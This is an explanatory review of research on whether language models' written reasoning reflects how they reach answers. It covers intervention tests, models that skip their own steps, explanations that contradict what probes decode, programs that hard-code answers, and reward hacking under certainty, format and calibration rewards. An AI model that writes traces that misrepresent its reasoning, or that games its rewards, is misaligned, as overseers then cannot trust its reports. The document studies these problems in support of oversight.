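A model can translate a question accurately and write only valid steps, yet get the answer some other way, and the text would look the same. Researchers use two kinds of test for this. A consistency test checks whether the steps fit together and lead to the answer. An intervention test changes a step and checks whether the answer changes accordingly.

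### Two definitions

Wang, Alazali and Zhong defined both tests for a task small enough to measure completely. A transformer receives an expression, writes one intermediate step and gives the answer:

```
2 × 9 − 19  →  18 − 19  →  96
```

The answer is 96 instead of −1 because the task uses arithmetic modulo 97, in which the numbers wrap around to 0 after 96, like the hours on a clock. The question is e1, the step is e2 and the answer is e3. The correct rule for getting from e1 to e2 is f1, the rule for getting from e2 to e3 is f2, and the two rules combined are f.

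Under the consistency definition, a model is faithful if this holds for every question:

```
e2 = f1(e1)  and  e3 = f2(e2)
```

A model that writes a wrong step and then the right answer fails the test, which is good evidence that the answer didn't come from the written steps. Passing is much weaker evidence that it did, because a model that worked out 96 directly could still write "18 − 19" without using it.

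For the intervention test, the researchers overwrite the step, for example with 30 − 19, and let the model continue. They define two extremes:

```
Stepwise reasoning:   answer = f2(e2), whatever the question was
Skip-step reasoning:  answer = f(e1),  whatever the step says
```

A stepwise model now answers 11, while a skip-step model still answers 96. To count as perfectly faithful, a model has to reason stepwise and also write the correct step. (The second requirement is stricter than the sense of faithfulness used so far, in which a trace can be a faithful record of mistaken reasoning.)

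### How a model learns to skip its own steps

Wang and colleagues trained small transformers on two million of these chains. They corrupted some by replacing a number in the question or the step with a random one, leaving the answer unchanged. When the step is corrupted, the correct answer follows incorrect working, so a model can predict the answer better without relying on the working.

With clean data, the models learned to reason stepwise, although training didn't require it and answering directly from the question would have worked equally well. The researchers attribute this to training favouring the simpler rule, since getting to the answer takes one operation from the step and two from the question. As the share of corrupted steps grew, unfaithfulness stayed close to zero up to a threshold and then rose sharply. When the questions were harder but the steps were just as easy, the models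 tolerated more corruption before they began to skip the steps.

The length of training also mattered. With 1% of the questions and 10% of the steps corrupted, a model first learned stepwise reasoning, then went through a mixed phase, and ended by skipping the step. In the mixed phase, it answered correctly when the question and the step agreed, but spread its guesses almost evenly over all 97 numbers when they didn't:

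| Phase | Answer after the step becomes 30 − 19 |
|---|---|
| Stepwise | 11 |
| Mixed | Almost any number from 0 to 96 |
| Skip-step | 96 |

In the mixed phase, the answer usually changes but doesn't follow the new step, so checking only whether it changes is not enough. One of the researchers' measures counts how often the answer stays the same, and on that measure alone a mixed model could look nearly as faithful as a stepwise one.

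The same measure can also make a faithful model look unfaithful when the intervention should not change the answer. In another experiment, the questions had the form (a − b) × c, and the researchers singled out those where c was 0, 2 or half the modulus. When c is 0, the answer is 0 whatever a − b is. A model that followed every step would still answer 0 after the intervention, and the measure would count this as skipping.

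These transformers have three layers and write a single step, and the experiment did not include reinforcement learning, so there is no reason to expect the same threshold in a commercial model. But the mechanism is plausible outside the experiment, because worked solutions on the internet also contain wrong steps followed by right answers. It may help explain why the model that Puduppully and colleagues trained on scrambled traces could write invalid steps and still answer nearly every ordinary problem correctly.

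### The same tests on ordinary prose

Testing is harder when a trace has many steps and nobody knows which ones matter. For *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two experts labelled over 1,000 prose traces from four models as faithful or unfaithful. The labels often did not match whether the answer was correct. The experts labelled 185 traces with correct answers as unfaithful and 189 with wrong answers as faithful.

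The researchers then compared eleven ways of detecting the unfaithful traces automatically. One of them, an intervention test, adds a mistake to the trace and checks whether the answer changes. It worked fairly well on algebra, where each step tends to depend on the one before. On one model's algebra traces it scored 66.7 on a scale where 100 is perfect, compared with 37.4 for random guessing. It was less reliable on questions about facts, because the altered step was often a side remark. Altering a side remark doesn't change the answer, so the test flags the trace as unfaithful when it may be faithful.

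Language models that only read the traces agreed best with the experts, who also saw only the text. The experts looked for signs such as skipped steps or a justification that seemed to come after the answer. Agreement shows that both groups recognize the same signs, not that either knows what happened inside the network. A smooth, invented trace could fool both, and some of the intervention tests' apparent errors may be errors in the experts' labels.

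### Running one step alone

Named steps allow more precise interventions because each step lists its inputs. In prose, it's often unclear which earlier sentences a step is supposed to depend on. Cohen and Cohen used these lists of inputs to test modularity in Program Trace Prompting, in which the model writes the log of an imaginary program.

Let F_i be the name of step i, X_i its inputs and Y_i its output. The step is modular if:

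```
P(Y_i | F_i, X_i) = P(Y_i | F_1...F_i, X_1...X_i, Y_1...Y_(i−1))
```

The left side is the probability of each possible output given only the step's name and inputs, and the right side is its probability given everything in the trace so far. If the two are equal, the rest of the trace does not affect the step. For example, `sport_for('scored a touchdown')` should be just as likely to return American football after a line about a soccer player as after a line about a quarterback. This is close to what Wang and colleagues call stepwise reasoning, except that a modular step can be wrong.

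Cohen and Cohen can't observe these probabilities directly, so they test for the consequences:

1. They take a finished trace and choose a step.
2. They ask the model to perform that step alone, using the usual instructions and examples but none of the trace.
3. They put the new output in place of the old one and delete everything after it.
4. The model writes the rest of the trace again.
5. They compare the new traces with the originals by the share of correct answers, the number of steps and the sequence of step names.

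If the step is modular, the new traces should differ from the old ones only by chance. Interrupting and restarting a model might also change what it writes, so when the researchers found a difference, they ran a control that cut the trace at the same point and let the model continue without replacing anything.

They first tried the method on a step that they had sabotaged. In the sports task, `consistent_sports` compares an athlete's sport with the sport an action belongs to. The researchers removed the athlete's sport from its inputs, which leaves the step with nothing to compare:

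```
sport_for('Santi Cazorla')       -> 'soccer'
sport_for('scored a touchdown')  -> 'American football and rugby'
consistent_sports('American football and rugby') -> False
```

The model got 98.4% of the questions right, compared with 97.4% for the intact version, although it should have done much worse. The word "soccer" was still two lines up, and the model could use it even though the trace did not list it as an input.

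When the model had to perform the sabotaged step alone, its output matched the original only 56.8% of the time, but accuracy on the whole question was still 97.4%. After receiving the bad output, the model often added another call to `consistent_sports`, this time with the whole trace in view, and reached the right verdict. The average number of steps rose from 4.30 to 4.65. Because accuracy alone would not reveal the problem, the test also compares the length and pattern of the traces.

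The sabotaged trace would parse correctly and pass an audit of types, even though it is wrong about which information the model used.

Cohen and Cohen then tested ordinary steps. Of 25 steps in language tasks, three showed a significant shift. Two were in a task about faulty translations from German, where the model must find and then classify the error. The third was the `prove` step in a task about logical fallacies, where the control suggested that the restart might have caused the shift. None of the three changed accuracy significantly.

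The results looked worse on the algorithmic tasks. A step that evaluates "not" in true-or-false expressions was non-modular, a step that rewrites arithmetic expressions probably was too, and three others were unclear because restarting alone may have changed the traces. The researchers could also check the outputs of 16 algorithmic steps against real Python functions. The model got 97.5% of the outputs right within a trace but only 91.0% when it performed the steps alone. Some of that gap may come from the unfamiliar prompt, but one would also expect a gap if the steps use information from the surrounding text.

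A significant shift is evidence that a step isn't modular, but the lack of one doesn't prove that it is, because the sample may be too small. The experiments used 30 questions per task. If a step drew on other text in 5% of traces, there would be a 21% chance that none of the 30 traces showed it, and one or two cases would rarely produce a significant difference. A larger sample would help, but it could still leave out the only kind of question on which the step draws on other text.

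Even a perfectly modular step may have no effect on the answer. `sport_for` could correctly return "soccer" even if the model's verdict was already fixed. To rule that out, someone would have to change the output to "rugby" and check whether the verdict changes accordingly.

### Correct information inside, wrong explanation outside

Another way to connect a trace to the network is to look for the same information in both. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (Ananthula and Kumarappan, 2026) found that this method can be badly misleading.

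In their main example, a small model reads a piece of code, writes an explanation of it and then adds tags that state facts about the code, such as how its running time grows. An ordinary program supplies the correct tags for training. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to predict the tags from the model's internal activity over the explanation, and adjusted the model to make the tags easier to predict. With 12 kinds of tag, the classifier scored 98.6% on this model, compared with 28.6% on a model without the extra training.

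The explanations were fluent but described other algorithms. One piece of code was a selection sort, which puts a list in order by repeatedly finding the smallest remaining item, so its running time grows with the square of the list's length. The model tagged it correctly, but explained that the code "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass", in time proportional to the length. Only about 18% of the explanations that the researchers reviewed gave the right running time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three options.

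The experiment doesn't show how often models give unfaithful explanations without being trained to, because the researchers deliberately trained this one on explanations that didn't match the code. The model was also no larger than GPT-2, which dates from 2019. The researchers use "unfaithful" to mean only that the explanation and the tags describe different algorithms.

It does show that a classifier can find the right information inside a model while the model writes something else. The extra training rewarded the model's internal activity rather than what it wrote, and making that reward up to 10,000 times as strong did not improve the written explanations.

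In an experiment with Lean proofs, researchers paired valid proofs with explanations of why they fail, and invalid proofs with explanations of why they work. They trained one classifier on the model's activity over the explanation and another on its activity over the proof. The first always predicted what the explanation claimed, and the second always predicted whether the proof was actually valid. Both could be nearly perfect on ordinary examples, but neither score would show which text the model relied on for its own verdict.

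To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to alter its activity. In a simpler, artificial task, Ananthula and Kumarappan replaced the model's activity over one explanation with activity from another. The model's final claim changed to match in 73% to 89% of cases, compared with 31% for a model without the extra training. This is much better evidence of use than a classifier's score alone.

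### Whether the answer depends on the code's output

Researchers can test whether a model depends on running code by taking the interpreter away. Bai, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, did this to a model they had trained to use Python on competition mathematics, and its accuracy dropped significantly. They suggest that a model that has learned to rely on code may have become worse at solving problems without it. The drop therefore shows that the model needs the interpreter in general, but it doesn't show that a particular answer came from a particular run.

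*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) describes a cleaner experiment. After a model had solved one stage of a task with code, the researchers left the program and its output in view but told the model that it could not run anything more. They then gave it the next stage and allowed three revisions. The old program and the chance to revise helped little, so the earlier gain must have come mainly from running the code.

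Individual solutions can still differ from the average. About a third of the 345 correct solutions that Bai and colleagues analysed ended with a piece of code that failed to run. The answers in those solutions can't have come from that code's output, though they may have come from an earlier run.

Even when the code works and returns the right result, the model may not use it. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked to find the square of the shortest distance from the origin to the curve y = x²/2 − 9. Python returned the correct answer, 17, but the model answered 18, which it had got from its own reasoning.

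The researchers had a language model examine more than 32,000 solutions by models that use Python. Between 40% and 60% of the wrong answers involved a conflict between the model's reasoning and the tool's output, and the model followed its reasoning in over half of the conflicts. Cases where it ignored a correct result made up at least 15% of the errors for every model and benchmark they compared. These figures depend on another model's reading of the solutions, but readers can check the conflict between the 17 and the 18 themselves.

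Models also often make the opposite mistake and accept a tool's output when it is wrong. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 300 arithmetic problems, with every number the interpreter returned secretly altered. The false numbers were wrong by a factor of up to two, and half of them also had the wrong sign. On average, the models gave the false number as their answer 35.5% of the time, with rates from 4.9% for Muse Glimmer to 60.4% for GPT-5.4 nano. Even on problems the models could solve without a tool, the average was 33.5%.

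This directly tests whether the answer follows the code's output, and the result depends heavily on the model. Two models could produce similar records even if one copies whatever the interpreter returns and the other mostly checks it against its own working.

The written reasoning doesn't reliably show which is happening. When one Qwen3 reasoning model gave the tool's false number as its answer, its reasoning mentioned a conflict 87.9% of the time and contained the correct value 73.0% of the time. A reader who saw the correct value would expect the model to use it. Instead, the model followed the tool's output over its written reasoning, the reverse of what happened in the example from Xu and colleagues.

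The act of calling a tool may matter too. When six of the models received the false numbers in a message from the user instead of from the interpreter, they adopted them only 1.8% of the time, compared with 40.2%. (The two set-ups differed in other ways, so the source of the number may not be the whole explanation.)

*The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) separates the effect of calling a tool from the effect of the tool's output, in models that can zoom in on part of an image. Zooming in might make a model more confident in its first guess, whatever the enlarged picture shows. The researchers therefore keep the call but replace the enlarged picture with a misleading one. If the answer shifts as much as it did with the real picture, the real picture contributed nothing. The same comparison would work for code.

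### A program that prints a finished answer

Supporters of program-aided reasoning can reply that a model can't ignore the interpreter's output if ordinary software copies it into the answer, as in the system that Gao and colleagues built. That is true, but it settles only the last stage, from the program to the answer. Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning*, give an example from the 24 Game, in which GPT-3.5 had to make 24 from 1, 3, 4 and 6. The researchers told it to answer with code. It tried a few combinations in prose, decided that (6 − 1) × (4 − 3) was 24, and only then wrote a program, which amounts to this:

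```
a, b, c, d = 1, 3, 4, 6
result = (d - a) * (c - b)
print(f"({d} - {a}) * ({c} - {b}) = {result}")
```

The interpreter prints 5, so running the code did expose the bad arithmetic. But the hard part of the puzzle is choosing the expression, and the model had done that before it wrote any code. If it had chosen correctly, with 6 / (1 − 3/4), a similar program would have printed 24 and the record would have looked like a successful use of Python. Without the instruction to use code, GPT-3.5 wrote a program that solved the puzzle by searching through combinations of the numbers and operations.

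Changing an input exposes the one-line pens program but not this one. If the 6 becomes a 7, the program prints 6 instead of 5. A better test is whether the program solves the new puzzle. With 1, 1, 4 and 6, one solution is 4 × 6 × 1 × 1, but GPT-3.5's program would print 15.

*CodeSteer* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2025) found that models often write "text-like scripts that merely hard-code answers". It introduces a checker that scans a program for features such as loops, searches and permutations, and scores its complexity. The checker could flag the program above, but the honest pens program is just as simple, because the problem needs only multiplication and subtraction. A model could also write an elaborate search and then print an answer that doesn't depend on it. *CodeSteer* uses the score as one signal among several, which seems right.

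Newer models would more often choose the right expression first. That makes such programs harder to notice, because readers have less reason to look for the missing search when the answer is correct.

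## Whether numbers computed from a trace say anything about its quality

Audits, trace entropy and the pass rates of typed certificates all measure the form of a trace. In a more ambitious approach, *CoTs as Tractable Probabilistic Programs* (Richardson, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses Copper, a small domain-specific language, to turn a chain of thought into a program that calculates a probability for the answer.

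### Steps as weighted coin flips

A probabilistic program is an ordinary program that also makes random choices. In Copper, each reasoning step is a random choice with its own probability of coming up true. Conditions record which earlier steps each step depends on. The program returns the answer, or an error if a necessary step comes up false.

The paper's first example asks whether the members of The Police, the rock band, could perform lawful arrests. Slightly simplified, the model's reasoning becomes:

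```
P1 = flip(0.86)      # The members of The Police were musicians
P2 = flip(0.96)      # Only law enforcement officers perform lawful arrests
if P1 and P2:
    P3 = flip(0.53)  # So the answer is no
    if P3: return "no"
otherwise: error
```

Copper finds every combination of flips that leads to an answer and adds up their exact probabilities, rather than running the program many times and counting the results. Only one combination leads to "no" here, so the probability of "no" is 0.86 × 0.96 × 0.53 = 0.4376. The remaining 0.5624 is the probability of the error, not of "yes", because nothing in this trace leads to "yes".

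The three weights are likelihoods, which measure the probability the model assigned to the text of each step, given the question and the text so far. Copper also accepts other weights, such as the model's stated confidence in each step. Those figures were 0.7, 0.9 and 0.8, which give "no" a probability of 0.504. Using them instead of the likelihoods also changes the weakest step from the conclusion to the first premise.

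Copper also calculates a sensitivity for each step, meaning how fast the answer's probability changes as that step's weight changes. In a single chain, this is the product of the other weights:

```
Step 1: 0.96 × 0.53 = 0.509
Step 2: 0.86 × 0.53 = 0.456
Step 3: 0.86 × 0.96 = 0.826
```

Raising the weight of step 3 by 0.1 therefore raises the probability of "no" by about 0.083. In a single chain, the step with the lowest weight always has the highest sensitivity, so these figures are less informative than they look. They could be more informative in a program with several branches, where one step may support more than one answer.

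### Why longer chains score lower

In another example, a model writes arguments for and against a sea kayak fitting into a normal car. The argument against has three steps: sea kayaks are 14 to 18 feet long, most car interiors are 6 to 8 feet long, so the answer is no. The argument for has two steps: some cars have roof racks that can carry a kayak, so the answer is yes.

| Answer | Step likelihoods | Product | Average |
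|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.839, 0.990, 0.951 | 0.790 | 0.927 |
| Yes | 0.921, 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.921 |

The steps for "no" have a slightly higher average, but "yes" has the higher product because it has one fewer number below 1 to multiply. (The paper also prints a sketch of the program that tries "no" first. Taken literally, the sketch would favour "no", so the products are the better guide to what the researchers mean.)

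Richardson and colleagues call this a length confound and derive exactly when it occurs. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so a chain of n steps with an average log-likelihood of m has a total of n × m. Both totals are negative, and the one closer to zero wins. If chain 1 has the better average, it wins only if:

```
n1 / n2  <  |m2| / |m1|
```

For the kayak, the left side is 3/2, or 1.5, and the right side is 0.0828/0.0786, or about 1.05. The argument for "no" could be only about 5% longer than the competing argument and still win, but it is 50% longer. The penalty for extra steps grows quickly. If every step scores 0.95, a chain of 5 steps scores 0.77 and a chain of 20 scores 0.36, so adding even a useful check to the reasoning lowers the score.

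A penalty for length would make sense if each weight were the probability that a step is true and the steps were independent, since each added premise could be false. But the kayak weights are likelihoods averaged over the length of each step, and the steps aren't independent. Saravanakumar, Wesenie and colleagues point out in *Probabilistic Chain-of-Thought* that early errors carry forward, so a model can seem certain at each step and still be unreliable overall.

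Length can also be informative when the chains answer different questions. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) found that hard questions are over-represented among long chains. A score that penalizes length may therefore pick out some wrong answers only because it picks out hard questions, which doesn't help anyone choose between two arguments about the same question.

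### Averages and margins

Copper can combine the weights in other ways. In a second version of the kayak problem, GPT-4o gives a confidence of 0.4 in "yes" and 0.7 in "no", then writes three steps for each. The program converts each step's likelihood to log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), and averages them, which gives about 0.65 for the "yes" steps and 0.75 for the "no" steps. It then combines these averages with the confidence figures. If it first rescales the confidence figures to sum to 1, "no" gets a probability of about 0.67.

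Averaging removes the penalty for length but can hide a bad step. Suppose an argument needs three steps, with weights of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.1. Their product is 0.098, but averaging their log-odds gives 0.91, which is far too high for an argument that depends on the third step. Using the lowest weight as the score would mostly avoid both problems.

Richardson and colleagues also propose a robustness margin, which measures how far the weights would have to move to change the program's answer. Copper estimates it from the sensitivities and the gap between the two scores. In the first kayak example, the gap is 0.057. Raising the first "no" step from 0.839 to just over 0.90 would reverse the result, as would moving all five weights by about 0.014 in the right directions. That is a narrow margin, and rewording a sentence could easily change its likelihood by that much.

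A wide margin shows that the program's preference is stable, but the preferred answer can still be wrong. If a model assigns high likelihood to every step of a false argument, the false answer will also have a wide margin. The researchers say that their averaging method produces wider margins than likelihood alone, but they describe the case studies as ongoing and give no figures. They also haven't reported whether any of Copper's scores predict which answers are correct.

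### What a step's likelihood measures

A step's likelihood measures how expected its words were, so a true but surprising step can score lower than a false one in familiar wording. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) uses a related score to measure how predictable the steps in students' mistaken solutions are to a language model, and treats low scores as a sign of idiosyncratic human logic.

In the Police example, the step with the highest probability (0.96) and the model's highest stated confidence (0.9) is that only law enforcement officers perform lawful arrests. This is false in many countries, including Britain, the band's home country, where ordinary people can make a citizen's arrest in some circumstances.

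*Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether unlikely text is a sign of factual errors. Two small models reasoned through medical and biology questions, GPT labelled each step as correct or mistaken, and people checked many of the labels. The researchers then tried to identify the mistaken steps from their perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is. Perplexity scored between 0.48 and 0.61, where guessing scores 0.5.

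In one example, a model generates the claim that blood flow in leg veins is triphasic, a pattern that belongs to arteries. It then produces a made-up mechanism involving valves to explain the pattern, and gives "triphasic" as its answer. Likelihood is poorly suited to catching this kind of error, because once the false claim is in the text, an explanation that agrees with it gets a higher likelihood.

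A classifier that Zhao and colleagues trained on the model's internal activity did better, scoring between 0.73 and 0.79. That activity therefore contains some information about the model's errors that its word probabilities don't. But using the classifier requires thousands of labelled steps and access to the model's internals.

There is some evidence that a step's likelihood indicates its quality in mathematics. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) ranked the steps in 8,000 solutions by likelihood and by the scores of a model trained to grade mathematical steps. The two rankings scored 0.90 on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect. However, that measure can be high even for a random order if most of the steps get good grades, and the grades came from a model rather than from verified labels.

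*STEP* (2026) measures how probable the model finds each possible answer after each step, rather than how probable the steps themselves are. This predicted whether the final answer was correct better than the methods it was compared with, and the later steps were the most informative. The method needs a fixed list of possible answers, and it can't show which step is at fault.

Writing the reasoning in a formal language doesn't make likelihood much more informative about its quality. In *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty*, Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-V3 write logic programs for the Z3 solver and tried to detect the faulty ones from the probabilities of their words. Perplexity scored between 0.56 and 0.62, and a related measure scored between 0.52 and 0.70.

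A formal language makes it easier to compare several attempts at the same question. Ganguly and colleagues had models write several programs for each question, then counted how often each program used each rule of the language's grammar. If the programs are built in very different ways, the model may be unsure how to formalize the question. On the ProofWriter logic problems, this measure detected wrong answers with a score of 0.93 for OpenAI's o3-mini, but only 0.54 for a small Gemini model. The 0.93 is probably based on very few errors, because o3-mini's programs were right about 94% of the time and the test seems to have used only 100 questions.

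### Confidence in answers from programs

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 60% confidence, about 60% should be correct. The usual measure sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the mismatch:

```
calibration error = Σ (share of answers in group) × |accuracy − confidence|
```

Kabra, Rangreji and colleagues (2023), in *Program-Aided Reasoners (Better) Know What They Know*, compared reasoning written as programs with reasoning written in prose on five sets of problems. They sampled ten solutions to each problem and used the share that agreed on an answer as the model's confidence in it. Programs had the lower calibration error in all ten comparisons with OpenAI's models and in five of the ten with Meta's LLaMA 2 models.

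Greater accuracy doesn't explain all of the improvement in calibration. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 was slightly less accurate with programs than with prose (82.4% against 84.0%), but its calibration error fell from 0.05 to 0.03. When the researchers controlled for accuracy, programs still reduced calibration error by about 0.10 for OpenAI's models but made no clear difference for LLaMA 2.

A likely reason is that an interpreter removes arithmetic mistakes. Ten prose solutions that follow the same sound plan may give different answers because of such mistakes, whereas ten programs that follow it print the same number. Kabra and colleagues did find that the method with more similar solutions was usually better calibrated. But if a model always takes "5 broken" to mean 5 pens in each box, all ten programs print 21 and its confidence in the wrong answer is 100%.

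This kind of confidence also depends on how random the sampling is. With somewhat less randomness, the larger LLaMA 2 model's programs were better calibrated than its prose on all five sets. With almost none, the ten solutions were nearly identical and agreed whether or not they were right. At that setting, the model was right 46% of the time with programs on GSM8K problems with large numbers, and its calibration error was 0.38.

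In *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), Xuan, Zeng and colleagues asked a 3-billion-parameter model to state its confidence and looked only at questions it got wrong under every method. On a set of competition problems, its average confidence was 97% without tools and 87% after training with a Python interpreter. On factual questions, training with a search tool raised its average confidence from 88% to 95%. The researchers suggest the difference arises because code produces error messages when something goes wrong, while a search nearly always returns something that looks relevant.

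The comparison is imperfect because the two tools were used on different kinds of questions. Confidence of 87% is still far too high for answers that were all wrong. Neither study tested anything close to the leading models of late 2026.

### When a score becomes a reward

If developers train a model to raise a somewhat informative score, the score can become uninformative, because the model may learn to write text that scores well instead of learning to reason better.

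Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried this in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* with a small reasoning model and nearly 7,000 programming problems. One reward was the average log-likelihood of the model's own text, which is similar to the step weights in the kayak example. Three others measured the model's certainty in different ways. For comparison, they trained another copy of the model by running its programs on test cases and rewarding correct ones.

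At first the certainty rewards worked about as well as the test-based reward. Then the model's solutions shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 and became more repetitive, and accuracy stalled or fell. With the test-based reward, solutions were still about 5,300 tokens long. Short, repetitive text is easier to predict, which would explain the shrinking. The length confound doesn't explain it, because all four certainty rewards were averages.

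The training also made the certainty scores less useful for telling right solutions from wrong ones, because the model became more certain of both. Switching to the test-based reward after 50 training steps brought the model to about the same accuracy as using that reward from the start, but switching after 105 steps did not.

The design of the training can delay the problem. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) found that training a model directly to maximize its certainty raised accuracy at first, then caused a collapse. Training was stable when the model was instead rewarded for being more certain than in its other attempts at the same question. Jin and colleagues later used that paper's measure of certainty on code, and the model still collapsed.

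Kabra and colleagues measured confidence by agreement between samples, and rewarding that agreement has a similar flaw. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that if the reward goes to the most common answer, training pushes the model towards always giving the answer it already gave most often, even if that answer is wrong.

A model can earn a reward for format without writing out any reasoning. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), a model was rewarded for picking the better of two research ideas and for using the required layout. Late in training, it began to write only nine tokens, enough for the layout and the answer but no reasoning, and its rewards returned to their earlier level. A reward for passing an audit or a type check carries the same risk.

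Calibration can also become a bad target. One reward that Xuan and colleagues tested was:

```
reward = c − (q − c)²
```

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence. A wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. A model that has probability p of being right and reports q = p earns p² on average. On a question it would get right 30% of the time, trying therefore earns an average of only 0.09 more than deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. On one set of factual questions, the 3-billion-parameter model's calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.09, but its accuracy also fell, from 43.1% to 22.3%. A revised reward, under which any correct answer earns more than any wrong one, kept accuracy at 45.5% with a calibration error of 0.30.

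Scoring individual steps doesn't reliably help in training. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tried rewards based on another model's judgment, a measure of uncertainty, and rules that checked intermediate values. None gave a useful training signal, and those that seemed plausible suited only one kind of task.

The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes two promising reward designs. One bases the reward on the worst step, so a model can't make up for a bad step by adding easy ones. The other rewards the reasoning behind a program only if the program runs correctly, so a good score for the reasoning can't make up for a wrong answer.

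## Whether readers gain more than the model loses

A restricted language would be worth using if it helped people catch more mistakes than it caused, even if it yielded no reliable score and didn't reveal what happens inside the network. Many researchers have measured how a format affects the model's answers, but few have tested whether it helps readers.

### The same solutions as prose, code and a graph

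The most direct test comes from *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which used four versions of solutions to school mathematics problems, most of them with a planted mistake. The first version was static prose. The second was interactive prose, which appeared one step at a time beside the question and a summary of its quantities, with a colour for each quantity. The third replaced the prose with pseudo-code, which looks like a program but doesn't run, and the fourth replaced it with a graph whose arrows linked the quantities. Both kept the summary and the colours.

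The readers were 125 undergraduates at two American universities. Each student saw ten solutions, all in the same format, judged whether each solution was correct, and identified the faulty step if it wasn't.

| Format | Right verdict, % | Found the faulty step, % | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static prose | 73.5 | 66.1 | 64.7 |
| Interactive prose | 80.6 | 79.3 | 59.5 |
| Interactive pseudo-code | 82.5 | 80.1 | 60.1 |
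| Interactive graph | 85.6 | 85.2 | 57.9 |

All three interactive formats beat static prose on both measures of accuracy, but the accuracy of verdicts did not differ significantly among the three. No two formats differed significantly in the time readers took. Compared with static prose, pseudo-code improved readers' accuracy in finding the faulty step by 14.0 percentage points, and interactive prose improved it by 13.2. Nearly all of the benefit therefore seems to come from the interactive display, which can also be used with prose.

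The verdicts are less informative than the search for the faulty step, because nine of the ten solutions contained a mistake. A student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, which is higher than any group's score. The paper also prints the same test statistic for verdicts, faulty steps and time. Three different sets of data are unlikely to produce the same statistic, so at least two of the three are probably copying errors.

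### What readers like and what helps them

*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) tested a domain-specific language in which the model labels each piece of its solution as a fact, goal, premise or result and lists the earlier pieces it relies on. Software turns the labeled solution into a page where readers can click on a piece to see what it depends on.

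Eighty people recruited online each checked four solutions, two of which were wrong. The group given the labelled version rated it 6.1 out of 7 for ease of use and 5.8 for usefulness, while the group given ordinary prose rated it 5.7 and 5.4. But the labelled group judged only 62% of the solutions correctly, compared with 68% for the prose group, a difference that isn't statistically significant. Guessing would get 50%. Only 13 of the 37 people with the labelled version ever recognized a mistake, compared with 24 of the 43 with prose. The labelled solutions were about three times as long, which Schröppel suggests may have cancelled out the benefit of the structure.

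Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, found a similar split between preference and performance. They showed 50 people GPT-5's solutions in six formats, none of them code. With plain step-by-step prose, readers located the planted error 95.5% of the time and wrongly saw an error in 7.7% of the correct solutions. With the most popular format, which states a plan before carrying it out, they located the error only 57.1% of the time and wrongly saw one in 19.2% of the correct solutions.

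These percentages are not very reliable. Each person judged each format only once in this part of the study, so the 7.7% probably represents about two false alarms. People also saw the same problem in all six formats and could have used one version to check another. Still, the results don't support the idea that more structure always helps.

Together, the two studies suggest that people's ratings of how clear a trace seems are a poor measure of whether it helps them. That limits the conclusions we can draw from studies such as *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?* (Pal, Bau and Singh, 2026), in which 15 researchers rated the clarity of traces about medical calculations but didn't have to find errors in them.

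### Seeing what depends on what

Readers of a trace also want to know which steps mattered. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell this from prose. They deleted one sentence at a time from a model's reasoning and had the model rewrite a later one. If its meaning changed, the later sentence depended on the deleted one. Readers then saw the later sentence and four earlier ones, and had to pick the one whose deletion had changed it.

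The 80 readers, all with university degrees, were right 29% of the time, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing. Nobody reached 50%. A background in science or technology didn't help, nor did taking longer.

In one problem, a man runs 60-metre sprints. The later sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters" depended on the remark "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", although most people would expect it to depend on the earlier sentence that gives the distance. Deleting that earlier sentence did no harm because the model could still read the distance in the question, while deleting the remark changed what the model wrote next. This makes the test rather severe. It shows that readers can't predict what shapes the text, which isn't quite the same as showing that they misunderstand the argument.

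Dependencies are easier to see in a program that runs, because each line names the values it uses. *Interpretable LLM-based Table Question Answering* (Nguyen, Brugere and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that answers questions about tables. The model writes a plan in plain English, then translates each step into a short query in SQL, the standard database language. The database runs each query on the result of the previous one.

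The researchers showed 32 computer science students a table, a statement about it and the system's working, but not its verdict on whether the statement was true. Even with their technical training, the students predicted the verdict correctly more often when the working consisted of small steps and an English plan (93.0%) than when it was a single long SQL query (83.7%).

However, students who can predict a verdict can't necessarily tell whether it is right, because a student who follows a mistaken query perfectly will predict the wrong answer it returns. The researchers tested error checking only with language models as judges. One judge's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 64.2% when the language model transformed the tables itself instead of using SQL, and to 68.0% when the English plan was missing, so SQL and the plan both seem to help.

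This evidence is thin. None of these studies compares prose with a program that readers can change and rerun, although supporters call this the main advantage of code. The readers were mostly students or people recruited online, working on short problems. No study tested doctors on medical traces or engineers on an agent's work, and the planted mistakes may be easier to spot than the mistakes the best current models make.

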